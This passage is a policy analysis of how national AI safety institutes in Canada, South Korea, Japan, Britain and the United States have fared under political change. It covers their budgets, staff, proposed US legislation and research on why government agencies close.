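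He also gave the institute the work of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and making its expertise available to other countries. Two weeks earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. The extra £120 million can pay for more technical staff if the institute can recruit them.

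## Institutes in Canada, Japan and South Korea after changes of leader

Canada, South Korea and Japan all opened AI safety institutes in 2024 and changed leaders in 2025. The new leaders kept the institutes open and kept the word "safety" in their names, which the British and American governments removed from theirs. It is less clear how much these institutes can do. An office that writes guidance, awards grants and sends people to meetings costs little and meets little opposition, so it can outlast several governments even if it never becomes able to test a dangerous model.

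| | Canada | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2024 | November 2024 | February 2024 |
| Change of leader | Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney, March 2025 | Yoon Suk Yeol to Lee Jae-myung, June 2025 | Shigeru Ishiba to Sanae Takaichi, October 2025 |
| New governing party? | No | Yes | No |
| Host | The federal innovation department | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | IPA, a government agency for information technology |
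| Legal footing | Government decision and a budget line | An article of the AI Basic Act | Government decision, backed by a cabinet plan |

### Canada keeps the budget and the name

Trudeau's government set aside C$50 million for Canada's AI safety institute in its April 2024 budget. When the institute opened that November, The Logic reported that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that officials had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before their release. Carney, Trudeau's successor and also a Liberal, gave responsibility for the institute to Evan Solomon, the country's first minister for AI.

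*Question Period Note* (2025) is a briefing that officials at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada prepared for Solomon to use in Parliament. It gives the institute's budget as C$50 million over five years, the same as under Trudeau. It doesn't include staff numbers, so it can't show whether the staff grew or shrank after Carney took over.

The institute's office coordinates policy and deals with other countries, while other organizations do most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) manages grants to outside experts, and by late 2025 it had announced ten short projects and two longer ones. One of the longer projects deals with AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other with models that handle some dialects badly. The National Research Council, the government's main research agency, had started 13 projects on subjects such as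 deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous agents and new benchmarks.

This arrangement partly protects Canada's research, because the scientists would keep their jobs if a minister closed the coordinating office. But it leaves the government with few people who could examine a new model at short notice. The briefing mentions an agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere to collaborate on research and testing, and joint tests with other countries, to which Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. It does not describe any test of an unreleased frontier model by the institute's own staff.

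Carney's ministers have treated the institute as an asset. In July 2025 Solomon announced that the Canadian institute would give C$1 million to the UK institute's fund for alignment research, according to the Government of Canada (2025). In 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that "we launched" the institute because trust "underpins everything", according to a Government of Canada transcript. Trudeau's government had launched it, and Solomon would be unlikely to claim credit for it if he planned to close it.

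On 13 October 2026, while Solomon was visiting London, Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The two institutes will share information about frontier models, but the governments have so far promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (UK Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Exchanges would probably help Canada more than another declaration would, because Canadian staff could learn by working on the UK institute's tests.

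### What South Korea's statute protects

Yoon's government opened the South Korean institute in November 2024, before it had a legal basis (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December for declaring martial law. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, which includes a legal basis for a safety institute (The Asia Business Daily, *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*).

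South Korea is the only one of the three countries where a different party took power, but the change posed little risk to the institute. Lee's Democratic Party had a majority in the National Assembly that passed the law behind the institute, so the party had already supported that law when Lee became president the following June.

The Act took effect in January 2026. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the Act creates a legal foundation for an institute to oversee assessments of safety and trust. Lee's government could have removed the institute when the Act was amended that month, but the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) still has an Article 12 entitled "AI Safety Institute".

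The amendment also provides for an "AI institute", according to Digital Today. This is apparently a separate body, since the safety institute has kept its name and its own article in the law. The two could compete for the same researchers.

The South Korean institute has a basis in law, unlike its counterparts in Canada and Britain, but this gives it only limited protection. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate the institute but does not require it. A president would need the Assembly's agreement to remove the institute from the law, but a minister could neglect it without that agreement. The Act also leaves the institute's funding to the government's budget.

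A statute can't show how many evaluators an institute has or what they test. In a 2026 planning document, Japan's Cabinet Office grouped South Korea with Canada and Singapore as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community, unlike Britain and the United States, which built up testing ability inside government. This is a rough description by another government, so South Korea's case offers very little evidence about testing, though it is good evidence that an institute can keep its legal basis after a change of party.

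### Japan's money arrived before its staff

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. It survived one change of leader, from Kishida to Ishiba, before Takaichi took office. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party.

Takaichi has promised the largest expansion of any of the new leaders. On 19 December 2025 she told her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, like Britain's, according to the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). A committee of her party called for 60 as a first step. A week earlier, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported a draft that included the plan to double the staff.

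The extra money came quickly. The institute received 380 million yen from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, under Ishiba, and the government provided 23 times as much, 8.8 billion yen, from the one for fiscal 2025, under Takaichi. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses in the same document, the 8.8 billion yen is nearly $60 million, almost six times the US center's yearly budget.

Some of the expansion began before Takaichi, though the size of the increase was new. Ishiba's government passed the AI Act, which required a national AI plan, and its budget request for fiscal 2026 included a new item for the institute's work on the security of AI agents (Japan's Cabinet Office, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*).

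The staff had not grown by the spring of 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) counted about 30 people in March, including part-timers. In April the Cabinet Office counted 31, some of whom also had jobs elsewhere. Its timetable called for 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gave no date for reaching Takaichi's 200.

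Ministries were arranging to lend the institute 13 officials, mostly for one or two years. Three would work on AI security and national security. Most of the others would handle administration, guidelines for particular industries or relations with foreign institutes. Such loans can fill posts quickly, but the officials would return to their ministries soon after learning the work. The institute was also trying to recruit researchers but said limits on civil servants' pay made this difficult.

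The institute's staff of 31 cannot spend 8.8 billion yen, more than 280 million yen per person, without outside help. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a project plan from Japan's economy ministry, proposes paying companies to build data sets, a tool for testing AI agents and a program for evaluating models. The institute may therefore have better tests before it has enough people who can run them and interpret the results.

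The supplementary budget is also a poor way to fund permanent jobs. Takaichi's party wanted the institute to receive regular grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, and the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for it. In April the Cabinet Office was still considering both ideas, and noted that shared responsibility would require a change in the law.

### A frank assessment of Japan's testing

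According to its annual report, the institute released free software for evaluating AI systems during the year, wrote guides on red-teaming and responding to AI incidents, and set up working groups on robots and healthcare. It also signed an agreement with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, eight days after Takaichi took office.

The Cabinet Office judged the institute more harshly. It wrote in its April document that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself. A national research institute had prepared some of the AI safety institute's data sets, and contractors such as NEC had built the automated testing tool that the AI safety institute released under its own name. The AI safety institute did not check models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office concluded that it had ended up only producing guides for companies.

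The Cabinet Office was arguing for a larger institute, so it had a reason to stress these weaknesses, but its examples fit the institute's own account. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization", whose members work under different rules for handling information, and says this makes it hard to respond quickly. The Anthropic agreement did not clearly solve the problem of access either. The main items the Cabinet Office lists are sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and exchanging views, with no mention of testing models before release.

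Japan's institute survived two changes of prime minister, but it had little testing capacity to lose at the time. Takaichi's government now wants to build that capacity. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, which requires the institute to evaluate frontier models that could threaten national security and to assess their hacking abilities. The plan also repeats a call for more technical staff, which suggests that the earlier expansion was incomplete. It replaced a plan less than seven months old, so a future cabinet could presumably drop these instructions just as quickly.

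Japan's AI Safety Institute had reorganized its secretariat by July. The secretariat had six teams in March, but the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) shows three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification. Two of the three are now named for testing work, although the chart does not show how many people each has.

A proposed Japanese law might strengthen the institute's case for staff, because officials would need someone who can tell whether a company's safety measures work. On 11 November a government working group discussed a draft that would require developers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report to the state, with penalties for ignoring official orders. The existing law allows only investigations, guidance and advice, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

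### The international network under British coordination

All three institutes belong to an international network that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Britain, the United States, the European Union, France, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. The Japanese institute's July 2026 presentation still lists all ten members, with Britain now as coordinator.

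At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science*. The US had removed "safety" from the name of its own center six months earlier, and the network's new name would be easier for the Trump administration to accept. Several members have kept "safety" in their own institutes' names, so the network's name is poor evidence of what they do at home.

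The network kept working through the changes of leader. It met in Paris in February 2025 and in Vancouver that July, where Carney's government hosted. There the members released reports on two joint testing exercises and made decisions about the network's priorities and how to run it. In February 2026 they met in India and published a paper on where they agreed about evaluating AI and which questions remained open. South Korea was still a member in July 2026, more than a year after Lee became president.

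Joint exercises let small institutes contribute something that larger ones lack, such as tests in their own languages. Japan leads the network's work on joint testing, although its government says it can't yet evaluate models alone. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on AI-generated content. These roles give an institute experience and give its government a reason to keep it, but they don't provide early access to a model or the computing power to test one thoroughly.

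In September 2026 Solomon said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about setting up an AI safety organization (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November Canada signed the Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety and security, along with several other countries and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). An organization only for G7 members would leave out four members of the existing network: Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

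## Whether an act of Congress would protect the US center

Members of Congress first tried to write the US center into law in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act that July, and the House Science Committee approved a different version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, in September (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*). Neither bill got a vote of the full House or Senate, and both expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Donald Trump took office.

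The institute survived anyway because Trump's officials chose to keep it. A later president might not, and the center's supporters are still trying to pass a law. The same four senators, two from each party, have reintroduced their bill in the current Congress. A House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, opens with a section on the center.

### The bill of June 2026

The bill that has made the most progress is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) (H.R. 9363), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 18 June. His co-sponsors were a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later.

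The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that members debated, would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The name would keep the old initials, CAISI, and omit "super intelligence," which Trump has since introduced. The center would have to measure AI risks to national and economic security, test both American models and those of foreign adversaries, and offer developers voluntary agreements that could cover both classified and unclassified tests. Allowing classified tests would weaken one argument for sending the most sensitive work to the National Security Agency, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 mandate mentions only unclassified evaluations.

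Members added several duties by voice vote. One amendment, from California Democrat George Whitesides, would have the center assess trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development", according to the House Science Committee. This would restore part of a subject that Lutnick left off his list of example risks.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is twice the center's recent budget but less than the $28 million the White House requested for 2027. $20 million would pay for about 60 technical staff, by the rough method used earlier for the center's budget. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, enough for about 300. Roll Call reported that he then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the center needed.

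In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but that the committee should not endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop. Both parties' leaders therefore wanted a larger center than the one they voted for, but evidently expected a higher figure to lose support elsewhere in the House. The unanimous vote is good evidence that few members object to the center's existence, but only weak evidence that Congress would pay for a big one.

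Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on expert hiring. The bill would let the secretary recruit up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The limit is carelessly drafted. It covers appointments "under this subsection", which also gives the secretary the power to appoint all the center's other employees. Taken literally, it would cap the whole staff at 15, about half the center's estimated size. The sponsors clearly meant only the experts, but a hostile secretary could use the literal reading.

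The House has not passed H.R. 9363. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9363 before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again, as they did after 2024.

### Larger proposals with a different office

At the start of June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have given the center $300 million over three years and the job of certifying private auditors to check AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft includes text from the senators' bill, such as the provision for a director appointed by the commerce secretary.

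By late July the plan no longer included the center. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, which would give most of the new duties to an under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text created this position in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write rules for company safety plans and private auditors, with no authorized budget and no special hiring authority. The post's conclusion that this would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office" is reasonable for that text, though the sponsors have since revised the bill.

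Two more proposals followed, but none of the three is law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) found that each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

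| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | What the Commerce Department would gain |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | A regulator, with no binding federal safety standards to enforce |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | A regulator that must approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | A regulator with evaluators inside AI companies and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

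These proposals would add to the government's powers but not necessarily protect the center. As in Britain, a new regulator might hire its evaluators away from the existing testing office. Congress could therefore strengthen the government's overall AI safety capacity while the center shrank or disappeared. If Congress passed only a pared-down proposal, the center might lose its best staff to an office that was not yet working.

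### An office that lost its money

The Office of Technology Assessment had as secure a legal basis as a small US government office is likely to get. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its director had a six-year term. After the first two years, the law authorized whatever funding was necessary, with no end date.

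By 1995 the office had 143 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million, more than twice what the US center gets today even before adjusting for inflation. Republicans had just won control of both chambers and wanted to cut Congress's own spending as well as the rest of the government's. They gave the office no money for fiscal 1996 beyond what it needed to shut down, and it closed at the end of September 1995.

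Congress never repealed the office's statute, so in principle the office could easily be revived with only an appropriation. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the Senate did not agree. The office has now been closed for longer than it was open, so the surviving statute has done very little to bring it back.

The Office of Technology Assessment is an imperfect comparison for the US center because it worked for Congress, and a president could not have closed it. The center works for the president, but so far Congress has supported it more steadily than presidents have. Appropriators kept its budget level, and the committee vote was unanimous. The center seems unlikely to lose all its funding suddenly while that support lasts. But support in Congress can change at one election, as it did in 1994, and a statute would then do little to protect the center.

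### An office that lost its staff

The White House pandemic office is a closer match, because the president himself let it decline. Barack Obama set up a global health security team on the National Security Council in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. No statute established it. In 2018 Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved the team in a reorganization and moved its staff to other teams. Critics faulted that decision when COVID-19 arrived, and in December 2022 Congress established a successor by law, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy.

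Joe Biden opened the office in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general, and it grew to about 20 people. At the $230,000 per employee used earlier for the center, its payroll would have been a little under $5 million a year. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, nearly all of the staff left and he did not replace them. The office still had work to do, because bird flu was spreading through American dairy herds at the time. Trump's biosecurity adviser, Gerald Parker, worked from the National Security Council and left that July.

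Trump dissolved a pandemic team in 2018, when no law protected it, and left its successor nearly empty in 2025, when a law did. The practical effect was similar. The statute's main benefit is that a later president can refill the office on the first day without going back to Congress. That helps a policy office, which mainly needs a few experts with access to the president. A testing office would lose more, because it also needs working software, tests that keep up with new models, and developers who trust its staff, and four years without staff would destroy most of that.

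### Losses a statute can and cannot prevent

How well a law would protect the center depends on how a loss happens. The table applies the text of H.R. 9363 to losses the center has suffered or could suffer.

| Loss | Would H.R. 9363 prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A president or secretary formally abolishes the center | Yes, until the law expires |
| The secretary moves the whole center out of NIST | Yes, without new legislation |
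| Officials go to work at the White House on loan | No |
| The secretary forbids all tests of American models | Yes, on paper |
| The center tests one minor American model a year | No |
| The White House pushes out a director | No |
| Officials tell the center to stop publishing | No |
| The center stops hiring, or its best evaluators leave | No |
| Congress provides little or no money | No |

The law would protect the center best against open defiance, because a secretary cannot lawfully forbid what an act requires. The bill would let the secretary study moving the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department but would leave any change to Congress. A president who wanted the center gone would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or cut off the center's funding, or quietly weaken the center instead.

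Even an open breach of the law might go unpunished. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but not to do a broad job well. H.R. 9363 would require "evaluations and assessments" without saying how many or by when, so a court would have little to enforce. It is also hard to see who could sue. A developer that would rather avoid testing has no reason to, and a member of the public would struggle to show a personal injury from the lack of a test.

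The foreign aid agency USAID shows how much a determined president can do before a court or Congress stops him. It had been a separate agency by statute since 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed nearly all its staff and moved its remaining programs to the State Department, though Congress had passed no act abolishing it. On a smaller scale, NIST's semiconductor program had a statute and a large appropriation, yet it accounted for most of the agency's dismissals in March 2025.

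Most of what went wrong at the center in 2026 appears in the bottom half of the table. If H.R. 9363 had been law that year, the White House could still have blocked Collin Burns from running the center, and officials could still have stopped its public reports. The bill would protect the center mainly against formal closure, which has not happened.

### Clauses that would make a difference

The clause on publication is probably the weakest in the bill. It would allow the director to publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This at least leaves the choice to the director rather than a White House official, but the secretary appoints the director and could replace one whose decisions the secretary disagreed with. The bill would also bar the center from publishing a developer's information without the developer's consent. A stronger clause would require the center to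 publish a short, unclassified summary within a fixed time of each evaluation, and to tell Congress whenever officials withheld a summary and why. A court can also enforce a specific duty with a deadline under the 2004 ruling.

The bill would require a yearly report to two congressional committees on the center's budget, goals, staffing gaps, and new abilities of AI systems that could affect national security. This would help Congress notice if the center was losing its evaluators. However, the secretary would write the report and would also be responsible for any such decline. The pandemic office's law also requires regular reports to Congress, including a review of preparedness every two years, but the office was still left with no staff to write them. Congress could instead ask its own auditors at GAO to report on the center. GAO does not depend on the president for staff, so it could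 report that the center had stopped work even if the center had no staff left.

H.R. 9363 gives the director no fixed term, though a term alone would add little protection. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, and Bill Clinton and Trump each dismissed one before it ended. A notice requirement would be more useful. The president must give Congress written reasons at least 60 days before removing the head of the Census Bureau, who has a five-year term. By comparison, Burns lasted four days at the US center. Allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect would protect a director better, but it would invite a legal challenge because the Supreme Court has been reducing Congress's power to shield officials from the president.

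Vacancies are harder to prevent by law. The bill would give the secretary three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for appointing later ones. The federal law that limits how long someone can fill a job temporarily applies to posts that need Senate confirmation, and the director's post would not need it. A secretary could therefore leave an acting director in charge indefinitely. Lutnick left one in charge for months in 2026. Congress could set a deadline for filling every vacancy and let the senior career deputy take over if the secretary missed it.

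The higher pay in H.R. 9363 addresses a real difficulty in staffing the center. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the center needs to attract talented people for short "tours of duty" in government. But the bill would allow hiring without requiring it. It would set aside laws on appointments and pay, whereas the hiring freeze of January 2025 was an instruction from the president, which a secretary with special hiring powers could still have obeyed. Nor would the bill protect existing staff from dismissal. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, had left by the time the LessWrong post appeared, and no hiring clause could have made him stay. A minimum number of technical staff, with a duty to tell Congress when the center fell below it, would protect the center better than the present maximum of 15.

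A guaranteed budget is the hardest protection to write into law. One Congress cannot force a later one to appropriate money, so authorizing $20 million does not guarantee that the center will receive it. Congress would need to set a minimum in each yearly appropriation, where "not less than $20 million" would protect the center much more than the "up to $10 million" it wrote for 2026. Even then, a president might withhold the money. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to act, and the Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while the lawsuit continued.

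Permanent funding outside the yearly budget protects an office from Congress but not from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from appropriations, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment.

An overlooked clause in the bill would entitle the center's director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send findings directly to the National Security Council. This might have helped in June 2026, when the center's tests had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. The clause would give the center a way to reach the president's advisers without moving its officials out of NIST, though the advisers could still ignore the director or settle the matter beforehand.

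The whole bill, including these clauses, would expire five years after becoming law, although it authorizes money through September 2032. If Trump signed it at the end of December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. It would protect the center through the change of president scheduled for January 2029 but would expire before the one in January 2033.

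### The risk of a weak mandate

If H.R. 9363 became law, the difficulty of repealing it would also make it hard to improve. The bill would leave testing voluntary and give the director no power to write or enforce rules. Congress seldom returns quickly to a subject it has just dealt with, so members might treat a $20 million testing office as their answer to AI risk and lose interest in the larger proposals. The $20 million could also become the starting point for later budget talks, even though the White House has already asked for more.

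This objection has some merit, but the center has no regulatory powers to lose. Testing is already voluntary, so a statute that left it voluntary would keep the present arrangement, and Congress would face the question again when the statute expired within five years. The bill would also let officials define which AI systems it covers and update the definition as models change, and it would let the director test any other system that seemed relevant. An office that had kept its staff and its access to models would be more useful to a future regulator than one that had closed while Congress debated a stronger law.

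The confidentiality clause is a more serious problem, because it would make the mandate weaker than it is now. It would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a developer gave the center to regulate that developer's related activity. Suppose a company shared internal records showing that its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The center could warn other agencies, but they could not base a restriction on those records. The bill is unclear on whether the ban would also cover the center's own test results, which depend on access the company provided.

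The sponsors have a good reason to want some protection of this kind, since fear of penalties would discourage companies from sharing. But Congress could keep trade secrets confidential and still let agencies act on evidence of a severe danger. Without that exception, states would lose a possible source of evidence for their own AI laws, and a federal regulator created later might have to repeat tests the center already ran.

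## What the cases share and what research on agency survival predicts

None of the five AI offices has closed, but the American and British ones have each lost something. The table gives the date and likely cause of each loss.

| Kind of loss | US center | UK institute | Canada, South Korea and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | June 2025: a new administration dropped "safety". Autumn 2026: Trump replaced "AI" across the government | February 2025: "security" replaced "safety", perhaps partly to suit Washington | None |
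| Mandate | June 2025: the new commerce secretary dropped rights and stopped naming autonomy | February 2025: ministers dropped bias, probably for the same reason as the name | None known |
| Staff and money | 2025 and 2026: an unknown number of departures, during agency-wide cuts and a hiring freeze | None known; new money in October 2026 more than reversed a planned squeeze | None known, though Canada gives no staff figures |
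| Independence | April to October 2026: the White House reportedly removed a director, halted publication and planned to take over senior staff, amid alarm about Mythos Preview | None clear | None known |
| Closure | None | None | None |

The UK institute's worst setback does not fit any row, because a foreign government caused it. For at least 17 days in the autumn of 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from British testers.

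### Explanations the cases contradict

Five offices over three years are too few to prove any explanation of these losses, but a single clear exception can show that an explanation is incomplete. Most of the popular explanations have at least one.

A new governing party is probably dangerous mainly when it dislikes what the office does, although the United States in 2025, taken alone, might suggest that any change of party is enough. The parties that took power in London and Seoul had already supported AI oversight, and South Korea's institute kept its name and its place in the law. Some setbacks came well after the change of party. The US center's worst losses came in 2026, when the president and the commerce secretary were the same as the year before. In Britain, Labour waited seven months after its election victory before narrowing the institute's mandate, and the timing fits events in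 Washington better than the election.

The UK institute has become the best-resourced of the offices whose staff numbers are known, even though a minister could dissolve it by internal instruction. A weak legal footing therefore does not seem to be decisive. South Korea's institute is the only one with a statute of its own, and no hostile government has tested that statute yet.

The Canadian, South Korean and Japanese institutes all kept the word "safety" in their names, with little visible harm. The US center dropped the word but lost its public role a year later. The new name may still have helped it get through 2025, when Trump's officials were deciding what to do with the center, but there is no way to check. The center's 2026 name came from an order to the whole government, so it isn't evidence about the center itself. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, that order left existing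 legal definitions unchanged for now.

Small size could make an office easier to close, because it has few defenders, or safer, because closing it saves almost nothing. All five offices are small by government standards, so the cases barely test whether size matters. The UK institute is larger than the US center and has lost less, but ministers may have given it more money because they already valued it.

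Security framing has a better record. Ministers in London and Washington presented their offices as national security bodies and kept them running. Offices in Canada, South Korea and Japan survived without a similar change of identity, so the framing was not necessary. In the United States, it also gave officials a reason to move work to more secretive agencies and to stop the center from publishing. Security framing therefore seems to protect an office's existence and budget better than its openness.

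Testing that depends on AI companies' consent needs their support, but that support has not protected the offices from politicians. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements with the US center in 2026 while the White House was stopping the center's reports. Closeness to one company can even do harm. Collin Burns lost the director's job, reportedly in part because he had worked at Anthropic. The industry has access to Trump, who announced his Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It is unclear whether any of them used that access to defend the center.

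Rising demand for testing after alarming models and incidents explains much of what happened in 2026, including Britain's extra £120 million. But it cannot explain why Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200 in Japan four months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview caused alarm. In the United States, the same alarm increased demand for testing but also led the government to move much of the cyber work to other agencies. Demand for testing is therefore good evidence that a government will pay somebody to test models, but weaker evidence that the existing office will get the job.

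The explanation that best fits the cases is that each surviving office had a senior politician who could use it. Howard Lutnick had the DeepSeek report, Andy Burnham had a warning to take to the G20, and Evan Solomon claimed credit for an institute that his predecessors had founded. The US center lost influence when the Treasury and the National Security Agency became more useful to decision-makers. One reason to doubt this explanation is that it is easy to apply after the fact, since anyone could say that an office closed because no politician found it useful. It would be more convincing if it predicted the next loss, for example at an office whose findings ministers had stopped citing.

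### Why two counts of dead agencies disagree

Political scientists have studied many more agencies over much longer periods. Herbert Kaufman began this research with *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), which checked how many of the roughly 175 agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 27 had disappeared, or 15% in half a century, which is about 0.3% a year.

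*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found a much higher termination rate than Kaufman did. Lewis used the government's official manual, which lists closures, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. His text gives this as 62%, but the counts come to 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies in his main analysis existed for a combined 6,477 years, so they ended at a rate of 3.9% a year, roughly 12 times Kaufman's rate.

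Lewis criticizes Kaufman for looking at only two dates, which misses any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1953. The criticism is right, and the effect could be large. If agencies faced a 4% risk of closure each year, about four-fifths of those that opened in 1933 would have closed by 1973 without appearing in either of Kaufman's lists.

But the missing agencies explain at most part of the gap, because Kaufman's original group also survived at a far higher rate than Lewis's. Of the 175 agencies from 1923, 148 lasted until 1973, whereas only about 23 would have if 4% had ended each year.

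The remaining difference must come from the kinds of agencies Kaufman and Lewis studied and what they counted as an ending. Many of Kaufman's agencies were already old in 1923 and had survived their riskiest years. All of them belonged to executive departments, which may protect agencies better than independence does. Lewis also notes that older agencies were more likely to be backed by a statute. He counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if many of its staff stayed on. The National Biological Service, for example, ended as a separate agency in the 1990s, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

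Lewis is the better guide for a new AI office because he tracks agencies from their creation. His data are an imperfect fit, though, because he leaves out research institutions and programs and offices too small to appear in the manual, and the US center partly resembles both.

### What political turnover does

Lewis also estimated how circumstances change the *hazard*, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The hazard is about 67% higher when the president comes from a different party than the president under whom the agency began. It is about twice as high when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, because the agency then has fewer defenders who can block its closure. Agencies with a statute face about half the hazard of those without one. A separate budget line, his rough measure of size, made no clear difference.

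The effects are greatest when one party had full control at an agency's founding and the other party later gains full control, which more than triples the hazard of termination. Republicans gained control of the presidency and both chambers in January 2025, but the US center was not such a case because they already held the House of Representatives when Biden's officials founded it.

One of Lewis's historical examples, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, resembles the AI offices because its main product was information. The bureau had angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts. Southern conservatives also objected to its survey of a Mississippi community, and the conservative Farm Bureau Federation had long opposed the agency. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other agencies.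 An AI testing office can make enemies in the same way, by reporting accurate findings that powerful people dislike.

Britain's executive agencies, which deliver services at some distance from ministers, show a similar pattern. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially those that drew a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make closure more likely. This suggests that good work alone may not protect the UK institute, although it is a division of a department, not an executive agency, and may not follow the same pattern.

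### The dangerous years

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency is in most danger when it is new, before it has gained supporters. Others have reasoned that an agency is safest at first, while its founders are still in power, and becomes more vulnerable as they leave. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the danger first rises and then falls. In their model, politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, they wait until they are fairly sure that it is a bad one. An agency that survives this period has shown that it is probably worth keeping.

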